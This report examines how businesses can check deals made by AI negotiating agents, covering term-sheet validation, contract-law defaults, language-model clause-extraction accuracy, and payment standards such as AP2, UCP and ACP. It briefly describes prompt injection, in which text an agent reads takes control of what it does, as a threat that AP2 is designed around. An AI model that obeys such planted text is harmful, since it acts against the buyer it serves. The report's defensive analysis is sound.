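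None of these trials involved a fee, a payment date or a warranty, and none had a dishonest counterpart. Albayaydh and Zhao planned to record how often the layer intervened and whether that changed the result, but they report neither, nor do they report how much time the checks add. They acknowledge that the layer can't detect manipulation in prose that leaves every field valid. Their work shows that such a layer can run during a negotiation, but not that it prevents value shifting.

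Checking only the form of an offer would not prevent it. *LLM-X* (2026) describes a message exchange for personal agents in which a gateway can check typed offers against a fixed format. At the lowest of three policy settings, an agent accepts the first valid offer. Offer B is well formed, so a buyer should use such a setting only if "valid" includes the range and cost checks.

Agents should still be able to talk freely while they negotiate, provided that only the term sheet binds their principals. When Liang and Xu had their agents exchange structured offers without any messages, fewer negotiations ended in agreement, bargaining took slightly longer, and the agents captured less of the joint gain.

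### What the law puts in the gaps

Leaving a term out of the sheet doesn't usually void the deal. The Uniform Commercial Code (UCC) is a model law that US states enact with small variations. Under the version in the University of Delaware's *Delaware Statutes*, a sale of goods can be binding with terms left open if the parties meant to make a contract and there is a reasonably certain basis for a remedy. The model rules of UNIDROIT, an intergovernmental body that works on private law, take the same approach to international contracts. The law then supplies the missing term, which may favor either side.

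If the parties set no delivery date, delivery is due within "a reasonable time" under the New York State Senate's *Absence of Specific Time Provisions; Notice of Termination* (2014), so the total-cost formula has no date from which to count days late. If they name no place, the place of delivery is the seller's place of business, according to the New York State Senate's *Absence of Specified Place for Delivery* (2014). Other rules apply when the agreement calls for a carrier, according to official comments published by the D.C. Council. The place also determines who bears a loss in transit. If the contract requires the supplier to ship the parts but not to deliver them to a particular destination, the risk passes to the buyer when the carrier receives them.

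If a deal sets no payment date, the Code of Virginia's *Open time for payment or running of credit* makes payment due when the buyer is to receive the goods, and the buyer can normally inspect them first. This default is better for the manufacturer than Offer B's terms but worse than Offer A's 60 days of credit, which are worth $801. The term "60 days' credit" is also incomplete without a start date, because the period starts at shipment by default. If the parts spend two weeks in transit, the manufacturer has only 46 days to pay after they arrive, which costs it about $185.

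A buyer may have a warranty even if the warranty field is blank. Under the UCC, a merchant that deals in goods of the kind promises by default that they are merchantable, which includes being fit for their ordinary purpose. This implied warranty does not include a promise to replace every part that fails within 24 months. A supplier can also exclude it, so a contract with a 90-day warranty that excludes all others may protect the buyer less than one that never mentions warranties. The sheet therefore needs a field that records whether the contract leaves the implied warranties in place.

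If a contract calls for repeated deliveries and has no agreed end, the default lets either side terminate at any time with reasonable notice, which is more generous to the buyer than many suppliers' terms. The UCC also helps the buyer on quantity, because a sale of $500 or more generally requires a signed document and neither side can enforce the contract beyond the quantity shown there. A supplier with a signed term sheet for 1,000 parts would struggle to make the manufacturer pay for 1,200.

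These defaults are written for goods, but a bundle may also include services. The New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2026) calls a single transaction that combines the two a "hybrid transaction". Morgan Lewis' *New York Enacts 2022 UCC Amendments Creating New Regime for Digital Assets* (2025) notes that the recent amendments that introduced the term clarify how far sales law applies to such deals. The rules for goods may not cover a support plan, so the term sheet needs to state the plan's own length, renewal terms and notice period.

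### When the supplier's paperwork adds terms

A supplier's standard forms can also fill gaps in the term sheet. Suppose the manufacturer sends a sheet that doesn't mention fees, and the supplier accepts it on a form with two extra clauses, one excluding the implied warranties and the other charging interest on overdue invoices.

Under section 2-207 of the UCC (New York State Senate, *Additional Terms in Acceptance or Confirmation*, 2014), the form generally counts as an acceptance despite the extra clauses, unless the supplier makes its acceptance expressly conditional on them. Between merchants, the additional terms become part of the contract unless the offer limits acceptance to its own terms, the additions materially alter the contract, or the other side objects within a reasonable time. According to the official comments from the D.C. Council, a clause excluding standard warranties is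 a material change, while a clause charging interest on overdue invoices normally takes effect unless the other side objects. The manufacturer would therefore keep its warranty but owe interest if it paid late.

Code can't reliably sort additions into these two groups. *U.C.C. Section 2-207* (Davis, 2016) surveyed court decisions on six common kinds of clause and found that courts tend to decide most of them case by case, including warranty exclusions and limits on remedies. Refusing all additions in advance is safer. For example, CALI's *UCC Section 2-207* reproduces a purchase order between two companies, Ionics and Elmwood, that the seller could accept "only on the exact terms herein".

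If both sides insist on their own terms and their documents don't form a contract, but they ship and pay as though they had one, the contract consists of the terms on which the documents agree, plus the UCC's defaults. If the manufacturer's form requires a 24-month warranty and the supplier's form offers 90 days, neither period is part of the contract, and the manufacturer is left with the implied warranty. Both sides should therefore sign a single term sheet before either sends a form.

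International sales are stricter on paper. The UN sales convention, known as the CISG, applies by default to most sales of goods between businesses in different member countries. Under Article 19, a reply that changes the offer is a rejection and a counteroffer, unless the changes are immaterial. Article 19(3) lists subjects on which a change counts as material:

- what the buyer pays, and how and when it pays
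- how much the seller supplies, and how good it must be
- when and where the goods arrive
- how far each side is liable
- how the parties resolve disputes

The list is not exhaustive, but it doesn't name renewal, notice periods or cancellation costs, so a buyer can be less sure how a court would treat changes to those fields.

Courts do not always treat changes to the listed subjects as material. UNCITRAL (2004), the UN's trade law commission, reports in a digest of court decisions that a German court found it material when a seller supplied fewer pairs of shoes than the buyer had ordered. But another German court considered a seller's right to change the delivery date immaterial, and French courts ruled the same way on a reply that let the price rise and fall with the market. Immaterial changes become part of the contract unless the buyer objects without undue delay. A buyer who sends out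 a sheet with a fixed price and date, then fails to object to such changes, could therefore be bound by a contract that fixes neither. The validator should compare the acceptance with the sheet, and the buyer should object to any difference at once.

Taking delivery without objecting is risky for the buyer too. When the two sides' standard terms conflict, some courts keep only the terms that both sides' forms share and let the convention fill the gaps. Others apply the last form sent before the other side performed, which may well be the supplier's.

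### Making the sheet prevail

Two clauses on the sheet reduce these risks. An order-of-precedence clause provides that the sheet overrides any conflicting document. An entire-agreement clause provides that the sheet and any documents it lists are the whole agreement.

The precedence clause applies only where the sheet and the supplier's standard terms conflict. Suppose the standard terms include a 90-day warranty and a $300 storage fee. The sheet promises a 24-month warranty, which overrides the shorter one. But if the sheet doesn't mention fees, the storage fee contradicts nothing and may still apply. The sheet should therefore state that the buyer owes no fees beyond those listed. The supplier's form may also contain its own precedence clause, and the two clauses can cancel each other out. Signing one sheet also avoids that problem.

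The entire-agreement clause affects whether earlier promises still count. Under the New York State Senate's *Final Written Expression*, earlier agreements cannot contradict terms that the parties have set down in final form, but consistent additional terms can still supplement them unless the document is also "complete and exclusive". The Hawaii State Legislature's *Comments to Official Text* rejects any assumption that a document that is final on some matters covers all of them. Without the clause, a supplier could argue that a membership fee discussed in chat was a consistent additional term. The clause can also hurt the buyer. If the supplier promised free replacements in chat, that promise may no longer count unless someone enters it on the sheet.

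Both clauses have limits. Trade customs and past dealings can still explain or supplement even a complete document. If the manufacturer paid a pallet charge on its last ten orders, the supplier may argue that the charge is part of the price, though an explicit ban on unlisted fees makes that argument harder. The law of fraud, misrepresentation, duress and mistake still applies too, as Public.Law's *N.Y. Uniform Commercial Code Law Section 1-103* (2014) confirms. A supplier that lied about its parts can't rely on the clause as a complete defence.

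A court may also refuse to enforce a field as written. Under the UCC, compensation fixed in advance must be reasonable in light of the expected or actual harm. For example, $5,000 for a day's delay may be unreasonable if the delay costs the buyer only $200. A validator that counted the full $5,000 would make late delivery look profitable for the buyer, so it should credit no more than the harm the buyer expects.

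The entire-agreement rule covers only what came before the signed sheet, so an AI negotiator that agrees in chat a week later to pay for storage may have changed the contract. The sheet should therefore require any change to be made in a new signed sheet, and the parties must sign the version that the validator checked. Even then, if a buyer pays the storage charge for months without complaint, a court may treat this as consent.

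## Can terms written in prose be checked reliably?

Suppliers rarely fill in a buyer's term sheet unprompted. They send quotations, emails and pages of standard conditions, and the buyer's software has to turn this prose into fields before a validator can check it. A language model usually does this step, which is called extraction. The validator checks only the extracted fields, so if the model misses a renewal clause, the buyer signs a contract with a clause that was never checked. The hundred years of refunds in AgenticPay and the membership fee in E-Commerce Bench were also outside the structured offer.

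### From documents to fields

Extraction takes five steps:

1. Split every document into clauses, including annexes, footnotes and emails.
2. Map each clause to the fields it affects. A sentence about late payment, for example, may affect both the fee list and the payment dates.
3. Record the source wording beside each value.
4. Flag contradictions, such as a quotation that promises free delivery and conditions that charge for it.
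5. List the residual text, which is any contract wording that no field captures.

If the model records the source wording for each value, code can quickly search the documents for that wording and reject the value if it is missing. This catches invented clauses, but the model can still misread a real one. *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 on a difficult set of documents, where 49% of the extracted values were correct. Values with support in the document's text were correct about 35 percentage points more often than values without it.

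Splitting the documents makes mapping easier but contradictions harder to find. Fukui (2026), in *A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint*, planted contradictions between distant sections of four long documents. In a software agreement, for example, one section capped an indemnity and another removed the cap for data breaches. On two of the documents, Claude Opus 4.7 found 87.5% of the contradictions when a single copy read everything, but 15.0% when five copies each read a part and their reviews were merged into one report. The contradiction step therefore needs the whole contract, though it can still miss contradictions. Nine capable models still missed 21% to 38% of them when they read all four documents whole.

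Extraction can go wrong in four ways:

| Error | What the supplier's documents provide | What the term sheet records |
|---|---|---|
| Missed clause | A $300 storage fee on page 9 | No fees |
| Misread value | Payment 30 days after the order | Payment 30 days after delivery |
| Dropped condition | A 24-month warranty if the buyer registers each part within 14 days | A 24-month warranty |
| Term brought in by reference | "Our Service Conditions apply", and those conditions allow price rises | A fixed price |

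A dropped condition is easy to overlook because the recorded value, though incomplete, is correct. *BMMS* (2026) reports that its extraction of rules from documents about the conduct of AI systems kept the obligations but dropped their qualifiers.

Cross-references cause trouble even within one document. In *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025), language models turned legal text into formal rules. One provision let a company close a complaint only with the customer's consent or after complying with certain other clauses. The models mentioned those clauses but never linked the mentions to the rules they had written for the clauses, so the provision had no effect. When a contract refers to a separate document, the software may not have the text. It should list every document the contract names and leave the sheet incomplete until it has a dated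 copy of each. A person should review any reference to conditions "as amended from time to time", because the supplier may be able to change them after the buyer signs.

### A renewal clause in three places

Suppose the quotation for Offer B's support plan offers "12 months' support, free of charge" and the supplier's conditions spread the $2,400 renewal over three places:

- Clause 7 promises support "for the Term".
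- The definitions state that "Term" means the Initial Period and every Extension Period.
- Annex C provides that a 12-month Extension Period begins whenever the previous period ends, at a charge of $2,400, unless the customer gives written notice at least 60 days earlier.

The word "renew" never appears, so a search for it finds nothing. What goes in the support plan's fields depends on how much of this information the model connects.

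| Field | From the quotation and clause 7 | From all the wording |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 12 months | 12 months, then further periods of 12 months |
| Renewal | None | Automatic, at $2,400 a period |
| Notice period | 0 days | 60 days |

The manufacturer's term sheet forbids automatic renewal and limits notice to 30 days, so the validator would pass the incomplete version and reject the correct one.

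To get the correct version, the software should replace each defined term with its definition before it maps any clauses. It has to do this twice here, because the definition of "Term" contains another defined term. Clause 7 reads as a renewal clause only after both replacements. The source wording for the renewal field should include all three passages so a person can follow the link. If the software misses the link but still records the $2,400 in the fee list, the validator will reject the sheet because the charge has no approved trigger.

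Definitions like this one do mislead current models. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, took questions from CUAD, a public collection of 510 annotated commercial contracts. One contract required a distributor to report misuse of the "Trademarks", defined as only the names listed in an exhibit. Without that definition, GPT-5.6-terra gave the wrong answer when asked whether the distributor had to report misuse of a similar name that was not in the exhibit.

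Many systems show a model only the passages that a search retrieves. In Wu and Xiao's tests, those passages included the relevant definition only 29% to 44% of the time.

Supplying the definition raised GPT-5.6-terra's accuracy only from 78.7% to 84.0% on 1,500 contract questions, chosen to include many hard ones. It corrected 163 errors, left 157 in place and turned 83 correct answers into wrong ones. These figures are approximate because language models drafted the questions and the answer key, and some of the answers in the key were wrong. Some definitions also refer to other documents, as the definition of "Term" does to Annex C.

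### How accurate is extraction?

CUAD is the basis for most recent tests. *LegalHalluLens* (Yadav and Gurugubelli, 2026) gave four models CUAD's full contracts and asked them to extract all 41 types of clause. Gemini 3 Flash missed 4.5% of the clauses that were present, GPT-5.2 missed 11.6% and Llama 3.3 70B missed 18%. But when a contract had no clause of a given type, Gemini 3 Flash reported one 19.1% of the time, compared with 7.7% for Llama 3.3 70B.

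The models often found a clause but got its content wrong. A separate model compared the extracted clauses with the annotators' versions and judged 51% to 57% of the extractions wrong. The rate was 65% to 74% for clauses about obligations and 29% to 35% for dates and periods. The judging model rejected any answer that omitted or added a condition, and nobody checked its judgments against those of lawyers, so the true error rates could be considerably lower.

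When the models made errors, Qwen3-32B tended to drop conditions, while GPT-5.2 tended to add conditions that were not in the contract. Dropping a condition from a warranty makes the deal look better to a buyer than it is, but dropping one from a fee makes it look worse.

In *A Few Good Clauses*, Lincoln, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) report results for individual terms. They had lawyers label 24 contracts and scored each model by F1, which is 1 when a model finds every labelled term and adds no incorrect ones.

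| Term | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of renewal | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Length of renewal | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Notice to prevent renewal | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Time allowed for payment | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| Frequency of payment | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Limits on liability | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.72 |
| Total contract value | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The models were worst at some of the terms a total-cost validator needs most, such as the contract's value and the payment frequency. Part of the problem may be the scoring, which did not convert differently written amounts into a common format. The perfect scores for renewal notice are weak evidence of reliability, because few of the contracts had that term. The study also comes from Onit, whose own model ranked first.

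Older models did far worse on similar terms. *ContractEval* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4.1 mini scored about 0.9 on which law governs a contract but almost zero on the notice needed to prevent renewal and on uncapped liability. Better models explain only part of the difference from the 2026 results, because *ContractEval* required an answer to cover the whole marked passage, whereas Lincoln and colleagues often accepted any overlap.

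There is less evidence on warranties. Lincoln and colleagues had no warranty field, and Yadav and Gurugubelli grouped their error rates into broad types. CUAD does mark the duration of warranties, but results for a single type of clause can be imprecise. Tekin (2026), in *Abstention Errors and Segment Support in CUAD*, found that only nine of the 41 clause types are present in at least 30 of CUAD's 102 test contracts and absent from at least 30.

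Recognising that a clause is harmful is a separate skill. *XLaw-JP-27B* (2026) describes a test in which a model reads one clause from a Japanese contract, then lists its risks, suggests some points to negotiate and writes a better version. Claude Opus 5.5 covered 48% of the points on checklists drawn from official commentary. A total-cost validator needs less of this skill, but it depends on the model to identify which parts of a clause affect the price.

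### From one clause to a whole contract

A modest miss rate per clause can mean a high chance of missing something in a contract. If a model misses each clause with probability p, and n clauses matter to the buyer, the chance that it misses at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Model | Miss rate per clause | At least one miss in 10 clauses | At least one miss in 20 clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4.5% | 37% | 60% |
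| GPT-5.2 | 11.6% | 71% | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18% | 86% | 98% |

If a contract has ten important clauses, a model would have to miss no more than about one clause in 200 to keep the chance of missing any of the ten below 5%.

The formula assumes that every clause is equally hard and that misses are independent. Real misses probably cluster in badly drafted contracts. Suppose a model misses 10% of clauses overall, but all the misses fall in one-fifth of the contracts, where it overlooks half the clauses. With ten important clauses per contract, it misses at least one in about 20% of contracts, whereas the formula gives 65%. Without the independence assumption, the chance of missing at least one clause could be anywhere from p to n times p, or 4.5% to 45% for Gemini 3 Flash with ten clauses.

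Clustering should give little reassurance to a buyer whose supplier writes the contract. CUAD's contracts are ordinary business documents that nobody drafted to confuse a language model. A supplier that learns which wording a model overlooks can use it in every contract, and the average miss rate is then a poor guide to how often the model will miss terms in that supplier's contracts.

Misses are also more dangerous when the validator doesn't catch them. If the model misses the warranty, the warranty field stays blank and the validator rejects the sheet. If it misses a fee or a renewal, it may well enter "none", which the validator accepts. The model should instead enter "not found", and the validator should treat that as a blank until the supplier confirms that there is no such term.

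### A model as judge or fixed rules?

To check whether the term sheet matches the documents, a buyer can use another language model or fixed rules, such as a search for particular words. *Constitutional Gating and Deterministic Recovery for Multi-Agent LLM Negotiation* (Nakatsu and Wang, 2026) compares the two on a small scale, using sales messages instead of contracts. In the experiment, AI agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to arrange a meeting with a simulated executive. When the conversation got stuck, the model wrote a new message that had to include a question, a mention of overworked analysts, an offer of extra research capacity, and a trial at the full price.

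The model wrote one such message in each of five runs. A judge running on the same model approved four of them, but all five failed a fixed check for the required wording.

This does not prove that the judge made four mistakes. Nakatsu and Wang did not keep the messages, so nobody can tell what was missing. The instructions for writing the message never mentioned the offer of extra capacity, and the judge worked from general sales principles, not from the list of words. The fixed check also accepted fewer phrases than the simulated executive did, so it may have rejected messages the executive would have accepted. The safest conclusion is that a model's approval does not guarantee that specific wording is present.

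Larger experiments give better reasons to distrust model judges. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same answer. Yadav and Gurugubelli had several copies of a model debate each extracted clause. The debate cut the number of invented clauses from 524 to 287, but the number of real clauses with wrong content fell only from 642 to 641. Models can apparently detect invented clauses more easily than their own misreadings of real ones.

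Fixed rules have the opposite weakness, because they miss wording their author didn't expect. *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text* (2026) gives examples from confidentiality agreements, where "Recipient" and "Receiving Party" can mean the same thing and information in "oral or written form" includes anything conveyed verbally. A rule that searches for "renew" misses the Extension Periods in Annex C. Adding "extension" to the search finds them, but the next supplier may write that the plan "continues". Rules also miss new types of clause, such as a right to substitute cheaper parts.

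Fixed rules therefore suit anything the buyer can specify exactly, including sums, dates and the buyer's own standard clauses. Models are better at finding terms that the supplier has worded. If either raises a warning, the other should not be able to cancel it.

### Comparing two extractions

A second model can extract the terms itself instead of judging a finished sheet, and code can compare the two results and send any difference to a person. The comparison works best when the two extractions use different methods. *Beyond Logprobs* (2026) describes a system in which one prompt starts from the list of fields and another starts from the document. The first prompt tends to produce a value even when the document has none, so its value is suspect if the second prompt finds nothing for that field.

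If two models each miss 10% of clauses independently, both miss a given clause 1% of the time, and the chance that at least one of ten clauses is missed by both is about 10%. If the second model misses half of the clauses the first one misses, that chance rises to 40%, compared with a 65% chance that a single model misses at least one of the ten.

Different models tend to make the same mistakes. On one set of multiple-choice questions, Kim and colleagues found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. The tendency was stronger among more accurate models. On Wu and Xiao's questions about invented company vocabularies, DeepSeek V4 Flash failed 78% of the questions that GPT-6-astra failed, compared with the 29% expected if their errors were unrelated. Asking one model repeatedly is no substitute for asking a second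 model, since DeepSeek V4 Flash repeated 41% of its wrong answers in all ten further attempts.

In an extreme case from *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), six leading models had to predict the content of a hidden clause in a contract for plastic bottles. In 84 runs, the models correctly predicted that the buyer had to pay for bottles it no longer wanted, but they never gave the right price. In 81 of those runs, they gave the same wrong price, the one listed at the start of the contract. Predicting a hidden clause is harder than extracting a visible one, but comparing any two of those 81 answers would not have revealed the error.

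### Refusing deals with residual text

A stricter buyer can refuse any deal whose documents contain wording that the term sheet does not capture. This catches new types of clause, because the software only has to detect that a passage doesn't fit any field on the term sheet, without interpreting the passage.

The software has to apply the test to phrases, not whole clauses. If it assigns the whole sentence "24 months' warranty if the buyer registers each part within 14 days" to the warranty field, the condition is lost. If it instead marks off only the words that the field captures, "if the buyer registers each part within 14 days" remains as residual text and blocks the deal.

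Taken literally, the rule would block nearly every contract that includes standard conditions, since the manufacturer's sheet has no fields for confidentiality or legal disputes. The buyer can keep a list of clauses that a lawyer has approved as harmless. Code can then ignore any passage that matches one of them word for word and send everything else to a person.

Reviewers could still have a lot to read. *Thomson* (2026) describes a test of finding drafting errors in contracts that prioritizes catching every error, because a reviewer can dismiss a false alarm with little effort. But that effort adds up when there are many false alarms. When Tekin set an older extraction model to be highly sensitive, it returned about 300 passages per contract, and only a fifth of them matched what the annotators had marked. Newer models are more selective, but a reviewer who sees mostly false alarms may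 start approving everything.

### Having the supplier confirm the sheet

The most promising remedy is to send the completed sheet back to the supplier to sign as the contract, with a clause that excludes the supplier's other documents. The extracted terms are then only a draft. If the model overlooked Annex C, the sheet will show "Renewal: none", and the supplier must either correct it or give up the renewal. The same applies to a misread date, a dropped condition or a term brought in by reference. The supplier knows its own conditions, so it can find these errors easily.

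This protection depends on a signature from someone with authority to bind the supplier. If the supplier only sends a chat message that the sheet "looks right", the standard conditions may still apply. If the supplier's AI agent confirms the sheet without checking it, the supplier may later argue that the missing renewal was a mistake. The supplier also has no reason to correct errors in its own favor. If the model recorded payment as due 30 days before delivery when the quotation allowed 30 days after, the supplier might sign anyway. The buyer therefore still needs the validator and the comparison of two extractions.

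A supplier with enough bargaining power may refuse to sign anything except its own conditions. The manufacturer can then pay someone to read them, which makes sense for a $50,000 order but not for a $200 printer.

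## What do payment standards, purchasing systems and consumer laws check today?

Payment standards for AI agents can already enforce more than a price cap. The most detailed of them, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), lets a buyer set the items, the quantity and the maximum total payment before the agent shops. But it has no way to set limits on the delivery date, the warranty or a renewal.

Google announced AP2 in September 2025. It has since handed the standard to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association for open standards, according to Google's *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*. AP2 is designed on the assumption that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which text that an agent reads takes control of what it does. The protocol therefore treats every language model as a possible attacker and requires ordinary code to perform every verification step.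 A validator is kept separate from the negotiator for much the same reason.

### Open and closed mandates

The current version of the Agent Payments Protocol, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, relies on mandates, which are digitally signed records of what a user has authorised. The seller receives a checkout mandate, which covers what the agent may buy. A payment mandate covers the money and goes to the firms that move it, such as the user's wallet provider, the card network and the seller's payment processor.

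Either mandate can be open or closed. An open mandate sets limits for a purchase that the agent has yet to find, and a closed one authorises a particular purchase. A user who is present at checkout sees the finished order and signs the closed mandates directly. If the user is away, the purchase goes like this:

1. The agent drafts open mandates, for example for one pair of a named sneaker from one shop at no more than $200.
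2. The user reads the drafts on a screen that no language model controls, and signs them.
3. The agent finds an offer, and the seller signs it.
4. The agent writes closed mandates for that offer and signs them with its own key, which the open mandates identify.
5. The seller checks the order against the open checkout mandate, and the payment firms check the payment against the open payment mandate. If either check fails, the purchase stops.

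Older documents use different names. For example, the Agent Payments Protocol's *UCP Translates AP2 Requirements into Reality* calls the seller's formal offer a "CartMandate", a term no longer used in version 0.2 of the protocol.

Two of these steps have weaknesses. In the first, the agent drafts the limits, so the user has to notice if a useful one is missing. In the last, the seller checks the limits on items and quantity, and a dishonest seller could skip that check. The payment firms might not catch this, because to protect the user's privacy they normally receive only a fingerprint of the order rather than the order itself. The signed mandates would still be evidence in a dispute.

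A buyer can close this gap with its own validator. AP2 suggests putting the agent's signing key behind ordinary code that verifies each closed mandate before signing it. That code could also check the total cost, since it can read the seller's whole offer at that point.

### The limits a user can sign in advance

AP2 defines two limits for a checkout: a list of approved sellers and a list of items. Each item has an exact quantity and, if the user wishes, acceptable alternatives. In the specification's example, a user asks for one pair of shoes, red or blue, and one pair of socks. An order for red shoes and socks passes, but an order without the socks or with both pairs of shoes fails.

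The rule against extras would block the unwanted warranty that the mock shop in TrickyArena added to the cart, even if the warranty were free. But it applies only to what the seller lists as an item. A printer with a compulsory toner contract passes if the order lists only the printer and the contract is in the seller's terms and conditions.

The mandate identifies the item only by a product code and a title. If a seller shrinks a pack from 12 pieces to 10 and keeps the code, the mandate still matches the smaller pack. The quantity is a whole number with no unit, so its meaning depends on how the seller currently sells the product.

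For payments, the user can set:

- a minimum and maximum amount
- the earliest and latest payment dates
- the approved payees and payment methods, and the approved companies for initiating bank payments
- how often the agent may reuse the mandate, how many times, and the total it may spend
- a link to one particular checkout mandate

The maximum applies to the final payment, not the advertised price. With a $200 maximum, a $195 shoe with a $10 handling fee fails. A $150 shoe with a $45 fee passes, but that matters little because the total is within the limit. The maximum doesn't limit charges that arise after the payment.

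The limit on reuse controls only how often the agent can spend. A user might allow the agent to pay monthly, at most 12 times, and the agent could still accept a contract that lets the seller renew. AP2 ties each payment credential to one transaction, so the seller shouldn't be able to collect a renewal charge with it, but the user might still owe the money.

The date limits are also cruder than a payment schedule, because a buyer can forbid payment before March 15 but not before delivery. If the goods are due on March 14 and arrive in April, the payment still goes through as scheduled, before the buyer has the goods.

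In the specification's sample purchase, the user has authorised one sneaker from one shop for up to $200. The seller's signed offer comes to $199, with "Standard Shipping" and "30-day returns". The record includes both terms, but no limit applies to either, so the same mandates would have authorised the sneaker with no right of return and delivery in three months.

AP2 can catch terms in Offer B, from the earlier example, that a price cap would miss. Suppose the manufacturer signs mandates for exactly 1,000 parts, a payment of at most $50,000, and no payment before the expected delivery date. Offer B breaks all three limits because it requires 1,200 parts and a payment of $58,560, due 30 days before delivery. Suppose the supplier then drops the minimum order and accepts payment on delivery, but keeps the 90-day warranty and leaves the support plan's renewal in its standard conditions. The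 revised offer meets all three limits, with a payment of $48,800, so the purchase goes through. On the earlier assumptions, however, its total cost is $51.49 a part, so a total-cost validator with a $50 limit would reject it.

Even the limits the specification does include could cause trouble, because their units are unclear. The maximum payment must be a whole number of cents, but its example is 100.50, which looks like dollars. The overall budget is a "number", with 1000.00 as the example and no mention of cents. If one program writes a $1,000 budget as 100,000 cents and another reads the figure as dollars, the agent can spend $100,000. Implementers will probably notice a discrepancy that large, but it is a good reason to state the unit in every money field.

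### What the checkout standards record

AP2 leaves the contents of the seller's offer to other standards. It is designed to work with the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which Google uses for purchases inside Gemini and its AI Mode search. UCP's *Checkout Capability* defines a checkout object, a structured record of an order that the seller updates until the purchase is complete.

ChatGPT uses a rival, the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP). Stripe's *Agentic Commerce Protocol* credits it to Stripe, OpenAI and Meta. The ACP entries below are based on OpenAI's *Agentic Checkout Spec*, whose sample requests use the version dated September 12, 2025.

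In the table, "constrainable" means a user can sign a limit in advance and the standard requires someone to check it. "Recorded only" means the offer can state the term but the standard provides no such limit.

| Term | AP2 v0.2 | UCP checkout, August 2026 | ACP checkout, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Constrainable, as an exact number | Recorded only, with a unit | Recorded only |
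| Delivery | Recorded only, if the seller's offer includes it | Recorded only, through an extension | Recorded only, with earliest and latest times |
| Fees | Constrainable only as part of the total | Recorded only, as separate amounts | Recorded only, within the totals |
| Payment dates | Constrainable, as a range of dates | Absent | Absent |
| Renewal | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Warranty or refund | Recorded only, if the seller's offer includes it | Recorded only, in prose | Absent, apart from links to the seller's terms |
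| Bundles | Constrainable, if listed as items | Recorded only, as items | Recorded only, as items |

Neither checkout standard has any terms in the constrainable category, because both describe offers rather than a user's instructions. An optional extension can add AP2's limits to a UCP purchase. Without it, a person has to review the order on a trusted screen and complete the purchase. ChatGPT's checkout also ends with the customer clicking "Buy". Even when a standard has no field for renewal, a seller can still put a renewal in its conditions, where code that reads only the checkout object won't find it.

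### Where the Universal Commerce Protocol is strict

UCP handles ambiguous units well. If an agent orders 2.75 pounds of metal fasteners from a supplier that sells them by the kilogram, the supplier must either reject the quantity or convert it to 1.25 kilograms and attach a warning. It can't silently treat 2.75 as kilograms. This rule would prevent the confusion between metric and short tons described earlier, as long as the agent states the unit it means. If the agent omits the unit, the seller's unit applies.

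A seller can also change the quantity because stock is short or because it sells the product only in certain increments. When it rounds an order to fit those increments, it has to explain the change in a message. An agent should therefore check the order the seller returns rather than the one the agent sent.

The specification treats fees similarly. In one of its examples, goods cost $49.99, fees $5.49 ($3.99 for service and $1.50 for recycling) and tax $4.44, for a total of $59.92. The buyer's software must show each main line of the seller's order separately. If the lines don't add up to the total, an agent must not complete the purchase on its own. This check uses the same arithmetic as the structured term sheet. It catches a missing amount but doesn't test whether $3.99 is a fair price for "service", and it covers only charges due now. A restocking charge or late-payment penalty would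 have to be somewhere in the seller's terms.

The Universal Commerce Protocol's *Fulfillment Extension* adds the delivery method, destination, price and expected arrival. An April version of the protocol (Universal Commerce Protocol, 2026) required each delivery option to have a label and a price but made the earliest and latest dates optional, so a seller could offer "Express Shipping" without any date. A buyer that cares about delivery time should have its own validator reject any option with no latest date.

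### Where it leaves terms in prose

Warranty and return terms are harder to check. A UCP seller can attach a policy to an item and label it as a warranty or return policy, but the terms themselves are in a written description. Code can detect that a warranty exists, but to distinguish 90 days from 24 months it has to extract the number from the text, which can introduce errors. The policy is also optional, so a missing one could mean that the seller offers none or that the seller didn't list it.

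UCP also requires software on the buyer's side to tolerate policies of an unknown type, and allows it to leave out links of an unknown type. That makes sense for a shopping app, which would otherwise break whenever a seller added something new, but a validator should reject any type it doesn't recognise.

Signing the offer does not solve this. Under Universal Commerce Protocol's *AP2 Mandates Extension*, the seller's signature covers the whole checkout object except for the part that holds AP2's own data. If the object includes a description of the warranty, that description is fixed and the seller can't later deny having written it. But if the object only links to the warranty, the signature covers only the web address. The seller could rewrite the page the next day and the signature would still be valid, so the buyer needs its own dated copy of anything the offer links to.

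The extension may also reveal a user's spending limit to the seller. The payment mandate passes through the seller on its way to the payment processor, and AP2 allows one company to play both roles, so a seller that processes its own payments may be able to read the limit. By then it has already signed an offer, but it could use the figure in the next sale. An agent that buys repeatedly from the same seller would do better with a new limit for each purchase, set close to the agreed total.

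### Could a buyer add the missing limits?

AP2 lets anyone define a new limit by giving it a unique name, a data format and an exact test. A buyer could write one that requires a warranty of at least 365 days. If the seller's software doesn't recognise the limit, it must treat the limit as failed and return an error. The purchase can then go back to the user for approval.

This is a safe way to fail, but for the first buyers to demand a minimum warranty, most automatic purchases would become manual until enough sellers adopted the new limit.

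A bigger obstacle is that AP2 requires ordinary code to do the checking, while UCP's warranty terms are written in prose. Somebody would first have to add a typed field for the length of the warranty. UCP allows such extensions, so the main work would be getting sellers to agree on the field and fill it in. Delivery terms are closer to being checkable because some versions of the checkout standards already have typed dates.

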